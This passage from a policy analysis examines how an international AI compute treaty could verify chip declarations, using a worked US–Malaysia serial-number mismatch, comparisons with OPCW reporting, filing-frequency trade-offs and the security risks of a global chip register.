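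Both governments file by 30 April. The United States declares 10,000 accelerators exported to Malaysia in the first quarter, and Malaysia declares 8,928 imported from the United States. The difference is 1,072. With totals alone, the agency could say nothing more, but the portal can compare the two lists:

| Serial numbers | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 8,912 |
| Only on the American list | 1,088 |
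| Only on the Malaysian list | 16 |

On 2 May the agency sends both governments a query with the unmatched serial numbers. It could copy two features of the OPCW's reply form. States choose a cause from a drop-down menu, and a code identifies each case so that nobody has to name the other country in an ordinary email. Malaysian officials go through Eastgate's delivery records and find three causes, all of which resemble ones in the OPCW's guidance:

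| Cause | Servers | Accelerators | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller load was still travelling on 31 March | 130 | 1,040 | Malaysia declares it in the second quarter, and the agency stops counting it as a mismatch |
| An Eastgate employee mistyped serial numbers | 2 | 16 | Malaysia corrects its declaration |
| Servers are waiting in a free-trade zone at the port because of missing paperwork | 4 | 32 | An official finds them and Malaysia adds them to its declaration |

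The two mistyped servers explain the 16 unknown serial numbers on the Malaysian list and 16 of those missing from it. The agency closes the case on 22 May, 52 days after the quarter ended. Under the OPCW's yearly deadline, it would not have received the figures for another ten months.

The 32 accelerators at the port are the smallest part of the difference that the agency first saw, and the part most worth investigating. The OPCW would have ignored a gap of that relative size, because it counts a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds the chemical's declaration threshold. If a compute treaty allowed differences of up to 760 accelerators, roughly the number of H100s that corresponds to the threshold in the US export rule, a smuggler could divert 700 every quarter, or 2,800 a year, without prompting a query. Serial numbers let the agency investigate small gaps without also investigating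 shipments that were merely late.

Matching lists can still be false. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

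The lists would still help inspectors, who need a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. They could then switch on a sample of servers and check the labels for tampering. Resales are harder to track because American suppliers often sell through distributors and smaller resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone could follow every chip through that network. A treaty would have to require a new declaration from both states for each resale across a border.

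### How often should states file?

Chemical plants change slowly enough for a yearly declaration to be useful, but a data centre can double in size between two filings. Some foreign data centres that BIS has approved to receive chips must keep inventory logs and report every six months, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry that owners would have to update with the new owner and location at every sale.

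A rough calculation shows how much staff time each choice takes. Suppose a state has 40 declarable data centres, each of which receives, sells or moves chips 15 times a year, and the country's stock of chips doubles every year. Suppose also that its officials need four hours to check a full inventory from one site and half an hour to check a notice about one change.

| When states file | Staff hours a year | Age of the latest inventory | Chips it shows at its oldest |
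|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, within 90 days of the year's end | 160 | 90 to 455 days | 42% of the real number |
| Quarterly, within 30 days of the quarter's end | 640 | 30 to 121 days | 79% |
| Within 5 days of each change, with a yearly stocktake | 460 | Up to 5 days | 99% |

The yearly inventory takes little work but is almost useless by the time the next one is due. Event-based filing gives the newest information, and here it also takes less work than quarterly filing because officials do not recheck unchanged chips. It no longer saves work if sites change more than about 24 times a year.

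With event-based filing, when no notice arrives, the agency cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the owner has forgotten to report. Quarterly filings have due dates, so the agency would notice if one were missing. The yearly stocktake would catch missing notices, but by then chips could have been gone for most of a year.

The Convention already combines declarations due on fixed dates with notices triggered by events. The advance notices for Schedule 1 transfers work well, but there were only 29 such transfers in 2023, whereas there could be thousands of chip deliveries. A compute treaty could limit event notices to large deliveries, perhaps those of 500 accelerators or more, and cover the rest in a quarterly or yearly return. In the Eastgate example, notices from both sides in February would have revealed the four missing servers about three months earlier.

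No interval would keep track of customers. Eastgate could rent its chips to a different company every week, and its inventory would not change.

### What a portal cannot fix

The OPCW's record suggests that states file late mainly for reasons that a faster submission channel does not remove. Compute declarations might be easier to prepare because large companies can produce an inventory from their own systems, but officials would still have to identify every owner and check the figures. With quarterly deadlines, states could also be late four times a year.

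Concealment is a more serious problem. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on companies' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to check them. Under a treaty, the government that sends the declaration might itself be hiding something. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses taking a census of existing chips and the possibility that governments could press companies to falsify their records.

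For this reason, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives declarations a limited role. States would declare most of their existing chips when they joined an agreement, inspectors would search for the rest, and the agency would track new chips from the factory. The search becomes harder as the treaty covers smaller sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. Eastgate's whole shipment could sit in a building near that limit.

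Some treaty drafts rely on declarations only as a starting point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors monitor chip use continuously at declared sites and officials rerun declared computing jobs to check that the results match. If the agency could not get enough assurance, the state would have to switch the chips off. A portal could deliver the list of sites, but inspectors would do the verifying.

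### A few owners hold most of the chips

By 21 April 2026, only 42 of the Convention's 193 members had sent their latest ADPAs through SIX, according to the OPCW. A compute portal might work well with far fewer users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that a basic chip registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Without any treaty or compulsory reporting, Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

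Which states take part would therefore matter more than how many. If 190 governments used the portal but China and the United States did not, it would miss most of the AI compute it was meant to record. The OPCW, by contrast, needs broad participation because a weapons precursor can pass through almost any country.

Low uptake would matter again if the treaty also covered small owners. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. If the 3.36 million were as powerful as H100s, they could fill more than 30 clusters of the size in the 2024 American proposal. A treaty with a threshold of one megawatt, one of the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, could require the registration of thousands or even tens of thousands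 of data centres. Many would probably belong to companies that have never dealt with an arms-control treaty, and their governments would need the same training and support that the OPCW provides.

### A register worth stealing

A complete list of the world's AI data centres would attract spies and saboteurs. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for national registers of AI models, warns that publishing hardware locations could expose sites to physical attack, sabotage or espionage. It also cites the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office by attackers based in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that any body monitoring AI chips would be a target because of its access alone, even if it never misused that access.

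Governments might misuse the information. Sastry and colleagues worry that oppressive officials could abuse a chip registry, and they suggest tracking only particular chips or large quantities, which would affect individuals' privacy less. A threshold of hundreds of accelerators would leave out almost all private buyers.

The OPCW keeps sensitive data on a network without an internet connection, and a compute agency could do the same with addresses and capacities. Spies could still recruit an employee, so the safest approach is to collect less. The portal could compare shipments without collecting the actual serial numbers. Each government could run its list through a hash function, which turns each number into a code that is hard to reverse. Identical serial numbers always produce the same code, so the portal could match the codes instead.

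Serial numbers are short enough to guess, however. A computer that tried 10 billion a second would get through all 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers in 17 minutes. The exporting and importing states would therefore have to add a secret key to the calculation and keep that key from the agency. An intruder in the portal would then learn how many accelerators had moved between two countries, but not which ones.

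The extra protection would make mistakes harder to resolve. One wrong digit changes the whole code, so the 16 accelerators at Eastgate with mistyped serial numbers would look like 16 unknown ones. The agency could report the mismatch, but only the two governments could open their lists and find the typing error. Malaysia would also have to give inspectors the real serial numbers before they visited Eastgate.
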